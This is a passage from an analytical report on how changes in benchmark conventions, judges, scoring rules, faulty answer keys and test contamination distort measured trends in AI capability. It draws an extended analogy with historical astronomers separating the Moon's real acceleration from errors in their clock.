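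Averaging gives a single answer that treats both dates alike and leaves nothing unexplained. But B does not lead A by 20 points under either time limit, and the average hides how much better B uses an hour. Diewert begins with the economist Francis Edgeworth's 1888 remark that nobody can say which average is right without knowing its purpose. Someone choosing a model for hour-long jobs needs the 30-point figure, while someone extending a curve built from ten-minute runs needs the 10-point figure. The average is mainly useful for dividing up the credit for a past rise.

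In practice, the choice often depends on which scores exist. Statistical agencies long favoured the Laspeyres index partly because they can publish it before they know what people are buying now. Similarly, testers can calculate the real gain only under conventions they have used for both models. If they rerun only the old model, they can calculate it only under the new conventions. The problem grows with the number of changes. If the answer key, the time limit and the model all change, an analyst can introduce the changes in six orders, and each may attribute a different share of the trend to each cause.

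### Growth rates

A change in conventions can raise every score without affecting how fast scores grow. Let x be a model's score under the old conventions and y its score under the new ones. If y = x + c for every model, the change is an *offset*. Subtracting one score from another cancels c, so a gain of 10 points a year stays the same. If y = a + bx, with b different from 1, the change is a *stretch*, which multiplies every difference between two models' scores, and therefore the growth rate, by b.

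For a quantity that grows exponentially, such as METR's time horizon, the same rule applies to its logarithm. If new conventions multiply every horizon by 1.5, horizons of 10, 20 and 40 minutes become 15, 30 and 60. They still double at each step, so the doubling time doesn't change. But if the new logarithm grows 1.2 times as fast as the old, a doubling time of six months becomes five. Costa estimated a factor of 1.206 for the change between two versions of METR's measure, using seven models with results on both, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.021 to 1.390.

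An offset distorts the estimated growth rate if the analyst fits one line across the change. Suppose that under fixed conventions, the best scores in four successive years would be 20, 30, 40 and 50. If new conventions add 10 points from the third year on, the published scores are 20, 30, 50 and 60. The yearly gain is still 10 points on each side of the change, but a least-squares line through all four scores rises by 14 points a year. If the conventions instead add another 5 points every year, the published scores rise steadily by 15 points a year, with no jump to show that the conventions changed.

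Only a stretch that begins partway through the series, or keeps growing, can make a straight trend appear to accelerate. A constant stretch across the whole series makes the line steeper without bending it. Similarly, a clock that always ran slow by the same fraction would have changed the Moon's apparent speed without making it seem to accelerate.

### When the scores cannot separate the causes

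Many published curves contain only S(A, v1) and S(B, v2), because testers run each new model only under the latest conventions and don't rerun older models. Suppose the best scores in three successive years are 40, 55 and 70, and the conventions change every year. The rise of 15 points a year could come entirely from better models, entirely from changed conventions, or from models improving by 20 points a year while tougher conventions lowered scores by 5.

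The score in year t can be written as a(t) + c(t), where a(t) comes from the models and c(t) from the conventions. For any number d, adding d × t to a(t) and subtracting it from c(t) leaves every score unchanged, so the scores are compatible with any rate of real progress. Testing a hundred new models each year would determine the sum more precisely, but it would not separate the two parts if each model faced only that year's conventions.

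Rerunning one frozen model after each change in conventions is enough to separate real gain from the effect of the change, if the change affects all models' scores equally. Otherwise, the tester also has to run new models under the old conventions.

*CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models released since September 2024 had improved more on hard tasks than their overall progress would predict. On agentic benchmarks, new models nearly always run in new harnesses, so the effects of model and harness are "nearly collinear" and the data cannot show which one produced a gain. The study therefore used LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems that models answer directly, with no agent harness. It estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems only, then compared the model's expected and actual results on the hard ones. The newer models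 did better than expected, by enough to raise a success rate from about 18% to 25%.

This design removes the harness instead of measuring its effect, so the result applies to competitive programming and leaves the question open for agents. One convention, the number of attempts at each problem, still changed along with the models, from ten for most older models to one for most newer ones. Meng and colleagues added an effect of known size to simulated data with the same numbers of attempts, and their method recovered it.

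### How the lunar case compares

The analogy between the lunar case and AI testing is this report's, not one made by the astronomers or benchmark researchers discussed so far. Its usefulness depends on how well each part of the lunar case matches something in AI testing.

The Earth's rotation, which served as the clock, corresponds to the benchmark's conventions, and the Moon's orbit corresponds to the performance of successive models under fixed conventions. In both cases, the standard and the thing measured changed together. Sadler, in *Ephemeris Time*, a 1954 explanation of the new time scale, points out that an undetected change in the rotation is really "a change in the time-scale". A day was still called a day after it had grown longer, just as a benchmark can keep its name after its maintainers change the rules.

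Timings of the Moon alone gave astronomers only the sum of the two effects. Morrison and Stephenson (2002) write in *Ancient Eclipses and the Earth's Rotation* that estimates of both effects were unreliable until laser ranging determined the Moon's contribution, even though some of the eclipse records were potentially accurate.

Frozen models serve the same purpose as the Sun and Mercury did for astronomers. Astronomers timed these bodies with the same faulty clock and used gravitational theory to account for their real motion, so the remaining discrepancy could reveal the clock's error. A frozen model works even better because its ability does not change.

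The atomic clock corresponds to a separate test whose questions, harness and scoring stay the same and do not depend on the models being measured. Such a test is hard to maintain. Sadler wrote that a standard has to be both invariable and accessible, and the Sun met the first requirement better than the second because it moves slowly. Similarly, a saturated benchmark may have stable rules, but further progress barely changes its score. Independent tests are also scarcer than the number of published results suggests, because results that share tasks and methods can share errors. In the record Costa assembled, 52 of 71 quantitative results came from METR's time-horizon programme.

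Planetary theory, which predicted part of the Moon's real acceleration without using any eclipse timings, has no counterpart in AI.

Laplace's calculation matched the whole observed acceleration of the moon, and two later theories agreed with it. All three made the same mistake, so their agreement was weak evidence, although Adams wrote that one might have expected from it that only small numerical corrections were needed. An analyst who predicts that model B should score 40 points above A, and then sees a published rise of 40 points, could be misled in the same way. In the time-limit example, that prediction would be wrong under either set of conventions, and the match with the total would hide the error.

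The parts of a trend can also have opposite signs. The Moon's apparent acceleration was positive even though the Moon was really slowing down. Similarly, a large real gain and a harder test may cancel out, leaving a flat benchmark curve. If A scores 60% on an old test and 45% on a harder version, and B scores 60% on the harder version, then B is 15 points better than A on the same test, even though both have a reported score of 60%.

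Deriving a standard from the thing it measures can hide both errors and real change. Astronomers read Ephemeris Time from the Moon, so any steady error in the Moon's predicted motion was, as Van Flandern explains, "completely absorbed into the time scale". Similarly, if a benchmark's maintainers replaced the questions every year so that the average new model scored 50%, the average would stay at 50% no matter how quickly models improved. To avoid this kind of circularity, Meng and colleagues used difficulty labels that people had assigned before any model took the test.

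### Where the comparison fails

Unlike astronomers who study ancient eclipses, AI testers can repeat an old measurement with new methods. A tester who has the weights of a 2024 model can run it under the conventions of 2026, but nobody can go back and time the eclipse of 721 BC with an atomic clock. Stephenson, Morrison and Hohenkerk (2016), in *Measurement of the Earth's rotation*, had about fifty years of laser and satellite measurements, and they relied on evidence that tidal friction had not changed much since 720 BC to apply them to eclipse records going back that far. AI testers face a similar limit when a company withdraws an old model and keeps the weights to itself. Outsiders can then reinterpret the published scores but can't rerun the tests.

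Unlike astronomers, who had to discover that their clock was drifting, testers also tend to know when the standard changed, because maintainers announce new versions and usually list the changes.

No theory predicts how capable a new AI model should be. The closest substitute is the tendency of models to improve with more training computation. Costa tried to forecast progress from this relationship but found too little public data. Of 62 models, only seven had both an estimate of training computation and a METR time horizon, and 19 of the 27 closed models had no computation estimate. A line through seven points also cannot show whether more computation, better algorithms or different test conditions caused the rise. Testers therefore have to measure the real gain, because they cannot calculate and subtract it as astronomers did with the planetary part.

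The lunar parts also interact far less than those in the time-limit example, where the interaction makes up half the total rise. After twenty centuries, the tidal slowing of the Moon and the clock error each amount to thousands of arcseconds, but their interaction is only about 0.002″. It arises because the clock error is multiplied by a slightly changed lunar speed. Astronomers can ignore it and subtract the parts in any order. Changes in conventions also do not follow a rule like the one Spencer Jones tested, in which a clock error shifts each body in proportion to its mean motion. A longer time limit may help one model a lot and another not at all, so a single frozen model is a weaker check than Mercury was.

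Finally, the Moon's longitude is a single number, but a model has many skills and can improve at programming without improving at law. If scores rise on one benchmark and stay flat on another, the rise may come from a change in the first benchmark's conventions, or the two benchmarks may test different skills.

### What each cause predicts

Different causes leave different patterns, which a tester can look for by rerunning frozen models and by checking other benchmarks whose conventions have not changed. *Contamination*, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, raises a new model's score even under fixed conventions. By definition it therefore counts as part of the real gain, although the model may be no more able. Rerunning frozen models cannot reveal contamination, but checking other benchmarks can, unless their questions have leaked too. Rerunning frozen models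 also cannot reveal a change in conventions that helps only newer models. To find that, the tester has to run a new model under the old conventions. When several causes act at once, their patterns overlap.

| Cause of the rise | Frozen models, rerun under the new conventions | New models | Other benchmarks with unchanged conventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater ability | No change | Beat frozen models under old and new conventions | Scores rise if they test the same ability |
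| Offset | All scores move by the same amount | Lead over frozen models stays the same | No change |
| Stretch | Gaps between models grow or shrink by one factor | Lead over frozen models changes by that factor | No change |
| Conventions that favour newer models | Little or no change | Lead is larger under the new conventions than under the old | No change |
| Contamination | No change | Beat frozen models, mainly on leaked questions | No change unless their questions leaked too |

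## Changes in scoring rules and answer keys

Marking is the easiest of the conventions behind a benchmark score to check, because the tester doesn't have to run the model again. Marking an old model's stored answers under the new rule gives its new score with no extra sampling noise. Epoch AI did this in January 2026, after finding a fault in the grading program for one problem in Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, its benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists five OpenAI models and settings that had solved the problem. Tier 4 then had 48 private problems, so repairing the program could raise a model's score by 2 percentage points with no change in its answers.

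### Matching answers to the key

A marking program first has to find the model's final answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* requires the model to submit a short Python function that returns the answer. A model that never submits one gets no credit, however good its reasoning. Other tests ask for the answer in a box and use a judge model to extract it and compare it with the key.

A strict scoring rule accepts only the form of the answer in the key, while a lenient rule accepts any equivalent form. Recognising that two forms are equivalent can take mathematical skill. For one Olympiad problem, the key gave a sum of n terms, and GPT-5 answered n(n + 1)/3, rounded up to a whole number. The two are equal, but one judge marked GPT-5's answer wrong and another marked it right.

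Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, measured how much the choice of judge affects scores. They had two judges mark the same answers from five models to 4,181 Olympiad-level problems. One judge was Omni-Judge, an inexpensive model that the benchmark's developers had trained for the purpose, and the other was the newer GPT-5 mini. The gap between the judges' scores differed from model to model, so adding a constant to every score would not correct for a change of judge. On the hardest quarter of the problems, one model scored 12 points lower with Omni-Judge than with GPT-5 mini, while another scored almost 4 points higher. Gemini 3 Pro came first only when GPT-5 mini marked the answers.

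The newer judge was usually right. Two mathematicians checked 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the judges disagreed. In 14 cases, the problem or the answer key was faulty. In the rest, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, mostly because it misjudged whether two expressions were equal.

A tester who replaced Omni-Judge with GPT-5 mini between two test dates would report a 12-point gain on the hardest problems even if the tested model's answers had not changed. A tester who specifies the judge only by its product name may also switch judges by accident, because the company that hosts it may change the version behind that name.

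Keeping the old judge doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a model answers a share p of the questions correctly, and the judge rejects a share f of the correct answers and accepts a share g of the wrong ones. The score is then

score = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g

With f at 10% and g at 2%, a perfect model scores 90%, and each real gain of 10 points adds only 8.8 points to the score. The judge's error rate may also change. Ballon and colleagues found that the judges disagreed most on the hardest problems, so an unchanged judge may make more mistakes as models begin to solve them, and the curve would then understate the models' progress.

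### One attempt, several attempts or every attempt

GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 in a single run, 39% in at least one of four runs and 46% in at least one of 32, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025). On Tier 4, GPT-5.4 at its "xhigh" setting reached 38% with ten attempts at each problem. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports the same score for GPT-5.4 Pro without the extra attempts.

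*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people, grouped in families of four closely related questions. The five best of 18 models answered correctly on 96% to 98% of single tries. Their average fell to 86% when a family counted only if all four answers were right. Most of that drop is arithmetic, since four independent answers that each have a 97% chance of being right will all be right 89% of the time.

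Other models lost far more. In a comparison of twelve models, the share of families with at least one of four answers right ranged from 98.5% to 100%, but the share with all four right ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. The test still separates the models clearly under the second rule, although it is saturated under the first.

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports a similar gap when testers reword the questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the median accuracy of 21 models was 93.8%. The median was 77.8% when a model had to answer every wording of a question correctly to get credit, and 97.8% when one correct answer was enough. The gap comes from the rule for counting successes, since the original wordings were not unusually easy or hard.

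The scoring rule also affects how fast scores rise. A model that improves from 90% to 97% on single tries gains 7 points, but its chance of getting four questions in a row right rises from 66% to 89%. A curve that switched from single tries to consistent success would drop at the switch and then climb more steeply, even if the models kept improving at the same pace.

### Best settings and default settings

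OpenAI reported a FrontierMath score of 32% for o3-mini, while Epoch AI measured 11%. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* suggests that most of the difference arose because OpenAI tested its best internal version and Epoch AI tested the public one. Epoch AI lists possible reasons for such gaps, including a stronger harness, more computing time and a different selection of problems. A trend line that began with outside testers' default runs and continued with developers' best runs would rise faster than the models improved.

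Some published measures use the best result on purpose. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score that Epoch AI fits to a model's results on many benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's documentation, the index takes each model's highest score across settings such as thinking effort, to capture the upper end of its ability. But the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If two settings are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 3 points, the better score will be about 1.7 points too high on average. With five such settings, the best score will be about 3.5 points too high. If newer models come with more settings, this adds a small upward drift to the trend.

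### How faulty keys create a ceiling

An answer key can be wrong, or a question can be worded so badly that a correct solution doesn't match the key. Ballon and colleagues describe a problem that asks for all pairs of positive integers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists four pairs but omits 9 and 2, which also work because 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave a complete solution, and GPT-5 mini marked it wrong because it had been instructed to treat the key as correct. Other problems had lost their diagrams. For 28 of these, GPT-5 replied that it needed the missing information, and GPT-5 mini marked every reply wrong.

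Suppose a share e of the questions is faulty. A model solves a share p of the sound questions and happens to match the key on a share q of the faulty ones. Its score is

score = (1 − e)p + eq

If q is zero, a model that solves every sound question scores 1 − e, and progress seems to stop there. Below that ceiling, the faulty key shrinks measured gains by a factor of 1 − e. With e at 43%, a real gain of 10 points raises the score by only 5.7. If the maintainers then correct the key, every score jumps, and scores then rise 1.75 times as fast as before for the same real progress.

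Faulty keys can matter even when they are rare. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve models on 3,076 medical questions and found 107 that every model missed. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, reviewed the keys and judged 65 of those 107 to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous. Those 65 make up 2% of the test but 61% of the questions that every model missed. Among the 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed, the share judged faulty was 13%.

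No clinicians independently checked those verdicts, and models with overlapping training data can make the same mistake. Correcting answer keys to match most models' answers would also make the test circular, as Ephemeris Time was.

### FrontierMath before and after its correction

FrontierMath had a much higher error rate than its maintainers expected. Mathematicians had reviewed every problem, and second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a thorough human review would follow. On 12 June it released version 2, which corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

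Some of the errors had penalised correct answers. One public sample problem had a mistake in its statement, and several models had found the right answer to the problem as printed.

The ECI documentation gives error rates of 43% for Tiers 1–3 of version 1 and 40% for Tier 4. The index divides the old scores by the share of sound problems, so a raw score of 40% on Tiers 1–3 becomes 0.40/0.57, or about 70%. This assumes that q is zero, meaning that the model never matched the key on a faulty problem. If it had matched the key on a tenth of the faulty problems, the formula would give 63%.

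The errors had already misled Epoch AI about how hard the test was. In October 2025, it counted the problems that any model had ever solved, which came to 57% of Tiers 1–3. Allowing for errors in at most 10% of the problems, it estimated that about 20% were too hard for the models of the time. But 43% of the problems were faulty, so only 57% were sound. If the models had never matched a faulty answer key, they would already have solved every sound problem at least once. They probably did match some faulty keys, so the two 57% figures may agree by coincidence. Even so, faulty problems could account for the whole 20% that seemed too hard.

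Comparing the same system's scores on both versions shows the effect of the correction more directly. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a secondhand compilation, lists two such pairs of scores for Tier 4.

| System | Version 1 | Version 1 divided by 0.60 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 35.4% | 59% | 72.5% |
| Google's AI co-mathematician | 48% | 80% | 75.6% |

GPT-5.5 gained 37 points without any change to the model. Rescaling predicts a gain of only about 24 points for GPT-5.5 and slightly overestimates the Google system's gain. Neither error is surprising on a test this small, because each rescaled score has a standard error of about 12 points. The Google system also ran on version 1 without the computing limits that applied to the other models, so GPT-5.5 is the better frozen model of the two. According to Digital Applied, Epoch AI found that scores rose for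 all models while the rankings stayed similar.

Comparing scores across the two versions can be badly misleading. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 of version 1, and Digital Applied reports 87.7% for GPT-5.5 Pro on version 2, an apparent gain of almost 38 points. But if GPT-5.4 Pro earned all its points on the 57% of version 1 problems with correct keys, its score on those problems was also 87.7%, and the corrections could account for the entire gain. If it instead matched a tenth of the faulty keys, its score on the correctly keyed problems would be about 80%, and the real gain would be 7 or 8 points. Epoch AI would have to run GPT-5.4 Pro on version 2 to find out.

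The correction matters much less for low scores. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* compares Fable 5's 88% on Tier 4 of version 2 with a score "below 10 percent" for Claude Opus 4.5 in early 2026, before version 2 existed. Even if the older score was as high as 10%, rescaling would raise it only to about 17%, reducing Fable 5's lead from 78 points to 71.

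### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Progress on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, had slowed before OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tests.

OpenAI chose the 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, rather than a random sample. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

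In 49 of these tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions that differed in some detail. One set of tests imported a function called get_annotation, a name that was not in the task description, so a working fix under any other name failed. In another 26, the tests were too wide and checked for things that were not in the description. For example, one task described a single fault in a mathematics library, but its tests covered three. The other seven tasks had miscellaneous problems.

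The Decoder reported the 59.4% as a share of the whole benchmark, but it applies only to the audited tasks. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The true share may be higher, because the audit left out the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably. The tests for those tasks clearly accept some solutions, but they might also accept wrong ones. The Decoder also suggested that OpenAI might have a strategic interest in discrediting a test that makes its rivals look good, but the tasks are public, so anyone can check examples like get_annotation.

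If all 82 flawed tasks were impossible, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and a model at 80.9% would be only 13 or 14 tasks below it. The slowdown would then come mostly from the test. OraCore's *18 AI benchmarks now rank GPT-5.5, Claude, Gemini* reported a comparison in which the best score by June 2026 was 83.5%, 0.1 percentage points below that maximum.

The match is less convincing than it looks, because models can pass some of the flawed tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in at least one case its reasoning used project details that apparently came from its training data. A model that passed 31 of the 82 flawed tasks and scored 80.9% overall would have solved about 373 of the 418 sound ones, or 89%. That would leave 45 sound tasks unsolved, so real difficulty may explain part of the slowdown.

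The last 6 points of the curve are also hard to interpret. They amount to 30 tasks, about as many as the nearly impossible ones that GPT-5.2 solved. The newer models may have solved 30 more sound tasks, or they may have become better at guessing what faulty tests required. The total would be the same either way, so only results for each task could show which explanation is right.

### Correcting a test without losing the trend

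Maintainers should still correct a test after people start using it to track progress. A wrong answer key rewards models that repeat its errors and penalizes models that solve the problems correctly. It also limits the score a correct model can reach, which hides further progress. Version 2 of FrontierMath is a better test than version 1, and its scores are closer to what the benchmark was supposed to measure. When astronomers changed clocks, they published the difference between the old time and the new so that others could convert old observations.

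The equivalent for a benchmark is a set of old models' scores under both versions. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reproduces an announcement that Epoch AI had added version 2 scores for a selection of notable models, including recent Claude Opus models. The choice of models can affect the comparison. When Epoch AI corrected the statement of another Tier 4 problem in January 2026, it reran only the models that had scored above 10%. That saved money and probably missed little, but only the stronger models could gain from the correction.

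Every published score should come with the benchmark's version number, the judge's exact version, the number of attempts and the rule for choosing among settings. Maintainers should also explain how they looked for errors. An audit that covers only the questions models fail will mostly find keys that reject correct answers, so its corrections will tend to raise scores and leave in place the keys that accept wrong answers. Checking a random sample of the questions models pass would show how large that bias is.

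The most useful thing to publish is each model's result on every question. FrontierMath's problems have to stay private, but its maintainers could release the results with each problem identified only by a code number. Version 2 left 203 of the original 350 problems unchanged, so testers can directly compare old and new models' results on those 203 if the harness has stayed the same. This works even for models that companies have withdrawn.

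## Changes in what the test contains

Scores can change because of the questions as well as corrections to the answer key. Maintainers may introduce easier or harder questions, someone may reword the old ones, or newer models may be more familiar with them. Each of these affects a trend differently, and a published curve does not show which one occurred.

A model can become familiar with a test without any cheating, through contamination or through training on similar material. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) points out that when many developers work to improve their scores on a popular benchmark, they come to favour methods that suit it. Over time this has much the same effect as contamination, even if every developer acts in good faith.

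When a model scores lower on a new test than on an old one, the drop alone doesn't show whether the new test is harder or the model had already seen questions from the old one. The company Datacurve built DeepSWE, a coding benchmark that Epoch AI describes as 113 tasks written from scratch to limit contamination. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE, and suggests that some models had been doing too well on easier and possibly contaminated tests. If the new tasks were hard enough, even a model that had never seen a leaked question could score zero.

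### Fresh tests written to an old recipe

To separate real progress from changes in measurement, researchers can write a new test with the same sources, instructions and intended difficulty as the original, then run old and new models on both. Ideally, one of the models is older than the original test, so it cannot have trained on it.

Suppose such a model, A, scores 50% on the original test and 46% on the fresh one. A newer model, B, scores 80% and 70%. Familiarity cannot explain A's drop of 4 points, so the fresh test is probably a little harder. If the extra difficulty also lowers B's score by 4 points, the other 6 points of its drop come from familiarity. B's lead over A shrinks from 30 points on the original test to 24 on the fresh one.

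In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) used this design on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that developers had been using to compare image-recognition models for almost ten years. They took new photographs from Flickr, the original source, uploaded at about the same time as the originals. They then paid online workers to pick out the images that showed a given object, as the makers of ImageNet had done. For the final test, they chose 10,000 images that workers had selected about as often as the originals.

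Most models lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy on the new images. The best model on the old images fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and the much earlier AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The ranking hardly changed. The best model's lead over AlexNet grew from 26.4 points to 28.2, so the gains carried over. Later models lost less than AlexNet, whereas they should have lost more if their progress had come from familiarity with the old images.

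Across all the models, each percentage point gained on the old images corresponded to 1.11 points on the new ones. Recht and colleagues took this as evidence against growing familiarity with the old images, but the ratio is partly a result of the percentage scale, which compresses differences near the top. In logits, the best model's lead over AlexNet was 1.32 on the old images and 1.20 on the new. By that measure, about nine-tenths of the gain carried over, so little of the apparent progress is likely to be false.

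The fall in scores had more to do with how the researchers chose the images. Recht and colleagues also built a test from the images in the same pool that workers had selected most often. Average accuracy on it was 2 points higher than on the original test and 14 points higher than on the main new test. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues later found a bias in how the main new test was matched to the original, which they described in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020). The measured selection rates were noisy, so some images seemed to match the originals only by chance. After new measurements and a correction for this bias, 3.6 points (±1.5) of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Some of that remainder could be due to familiarity, if it had raised every model's score by a similar amount. Recht and colleagues said their design could not rule this out.

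### A fresh test of school arithmetic

Language models train on huge amounts of text from the internet, where many benchmarks are freely available. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces GSM1k, a replica of the GSM8K set of school mathematics problems. People wrote its 1,205 problems without help from a language model. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps. Other people then solved every problem without seeing the writer's answer, and the researchers discarded any problem for which the two answers differed.

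Several checks compared the new test's difficulty with GSM8K's. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Another group solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes. Two early language models that could not have trained on GSM8K did about equally well on both tests. The new test was therefore no harder, and perhaps slightly easier.

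Even so, some models lost up to 8 points. The drops were most consistent in the Phi and Mistral families, while the leading models of the time lost little or nothing. A curve of the best GSM8K scores would therefore have been about right, but one drawn through the smaller Mistral models would have been too high. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, so an overstated score did not mean that a model could only recite answers.

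Leaked questions explained only part of the drops. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of GSM8K, a sign that they had trained on it, tended to lose more, but the link was moderate. One of the models with the largest drops did not assign the text especially high probability. Its developers had trained it with feedback on individual solution steps, which may have taught it how GSM8K solutions usually go. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their training data and lost almost nothing. Searching training data for leaked questions can therefore miss targeted training and flag leaks that had little effect.

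### What has changed by 2026

More recent studies often alter existing questions instead of writing new ones, which takes less work but makes difficulty harder to control. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compares scores on 89 DeepSWE tasks with scores on versions that have slightly different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Without an older model that was never exposed to the original tasks for comparison, nobody can tell how much of these drops came from familiarity with those tasks and how much from the altered versions being harder.

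Another experiment in the same study gives better evidence, because it compares two successive models. Terminal-Bench 4.0 grades coding agents with hidden tests. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, and its test checks vocal ranges that the task never mentions. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included all four ranges. A model that knows choral music might guess them, but while solving 63 tasks, K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules on nine, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, on only one. An automatic judge made these counts, and they do not show how many points the rules were worth. Still, familiarity seems to have grown from K3 to K3.1 Pro, a leading open-weight model, whereas Zhang and colleagues had found it mainly in weaker models.

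The study also found leaked questions in base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. After answering a test question, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often wrote out other questions from the same test. It reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval with their reference solutions, including a spelling mistake in one problem. ERNIE had the highest average score of four base models on 20 benchmarks, at 85.2%. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked questions, its average fell to 68.6%, the lowest of the four. Two of the other models lost less than 2 points.

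Giving no credit for leaked questions can overcorrect, because the model might have solved many of them anyway. On GSM8K, it cuts ERNIE's score by 74 points, from 91% to 17%. But the published figures imply that ERNIE answered about 92% of the leaked questions correctly and about 86% of the rest. If ERNIE had not seen the rest before, leaks added about 5 points to its score. It may have seen some of them, since the researchers counted a question as leaked only if ERNIE wrote it out in full with its answer. A fresh test like GSM1k would give a much narrower range than 5 to 74 points.

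### Is familiarity a change in the model or in the standard?

Training a model on leaked questions changes its weights but leaves the test file unchanged. In this sense, familiarity with the questions is a change in the model, and any resulting increase in score counts as part of the real gain.

But the same question no longer measures the same thing. It may require reasoning from one model and only recall from another. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, therefore treat contamination as *differential item functioning*, which means that a question is easier or harder for one group of test-takers than their overall ability predicts. The item response formula then needs another term:

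logit p = ability − difficulty + familiarity

Adding the last term to ability treats familiarity as a change in the model, while subtracting it from difficulty treats it as a change in the standard. Both give the same predicted scores, so we cannot use the data to choose between them. Familiarity can count as part of the real gain if the question is only whether B beats A on this test, but it has to be removed if the question is about ability beyond the test. The lunar case doesn't help with this choice, because the Moon's orbit did not depend on how astronomers timed it.

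For a trend, the distinction matters less than the timing. In the invented example below, the best models of the four years would score 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% on fresh questions. The other columns include added points for familiarity.

| Year | Fresh questions | Same inflation every year | Inflation grows steadily | Inflation grows faster each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 48 | 40 | 40 |
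| 2 | 50 | 58 | 53 | 51 |
| 3 | 60 | 68 | 66 | 64 |
| 4 | 70 | 78 | 79 | 79 |
| Yearly gains | 10, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 10 | 13, 13, 13 | 11, 13, 15 |

Inflating every year's score by the same 8 points does not change the growth rate. If the inflation grows by 3 points a year, scores rise by 13 points a year instead of 10. Progress seems to accelerate only in the last column, where the inflation grows by a larger amount each year.

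A constant amount of leakage can even hide progress. Suppose every model has memorised the answers to the same 20% of the questions. A model that would score 40% on fresh questions then scores 52%, and one that would score 70% scores 76%. The published gain is 24 points instead of 30, because the better model would have answered more of the leaked questions correctly anyway.

All the columns rank the four models in the same order, so a stable ranking is little evidence that a trend is right. Xiao and Cheng compared rankings of 47 public models on original and paraphrased questions from four benchmarks and found a rank correlation of 0.997. The correlation was 0.972 when they used newly generated questions instead of paraphrases. This is good evidence that contamination rarely changed which model scored higher. It doesn't show that the gaps between models were right, and the models are old,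 from families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5. The method also cannot detect contamination that affects all models equally.

### Benchmarks that laboratories publicise

If laboratories train for the tests they advertise, their models should look more capable on those tests than on others. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) checked this with the statistical method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if at least one of eight major developers had published its own model's score on it. To keep the difficulty similar, they used only benchmarks created since 2024. They estimated the models' capabilities twice, once from nine optimized-for benchmarks and once from ten others.

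The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the publicised benchmarks. To see whether chance could explain the gap, Ho and colleagues repeatedly split the benchmarks into two random groups. They ran this test with different benchmarks fixing the scale. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, averaging 0.22, which means random splits quite often produced a gap as large as the real one.

Ho and colleagues describe 0.12 units as a sixth of a year of progress, or two months, but at their main estimate of 0.55 units a year it would be 0.22 years, or about two and a half months. They may have used the faster rate of 0.689 units a year that they found for the period after April 2024, which gives 0.17 years. The gap is modest at either rate.

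This result makes a large effect from publicised benchmarks less likely, but a comparison of only 19 benchmarks could easily miss a moderate one. Publishing a score is also a crude sign of training for a benchmark, and the two groups may have covered different skills. More importantly, the 0.12 gap is an average over models, so it doesn't show whether the gap changed over time. A gap that was the same for old and new models would not have affected the growth rate. If the gap had grown steadily from zero to 0.24 over two years, the average would still be 0.12, but capability would have seemed to grow 0.12 units a year faster on the publicised benchmarks, which is more than a fifth of the main estimate. Calculating the gap separately for each year's models would show which case is closer to the truth.

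### Reworded questions

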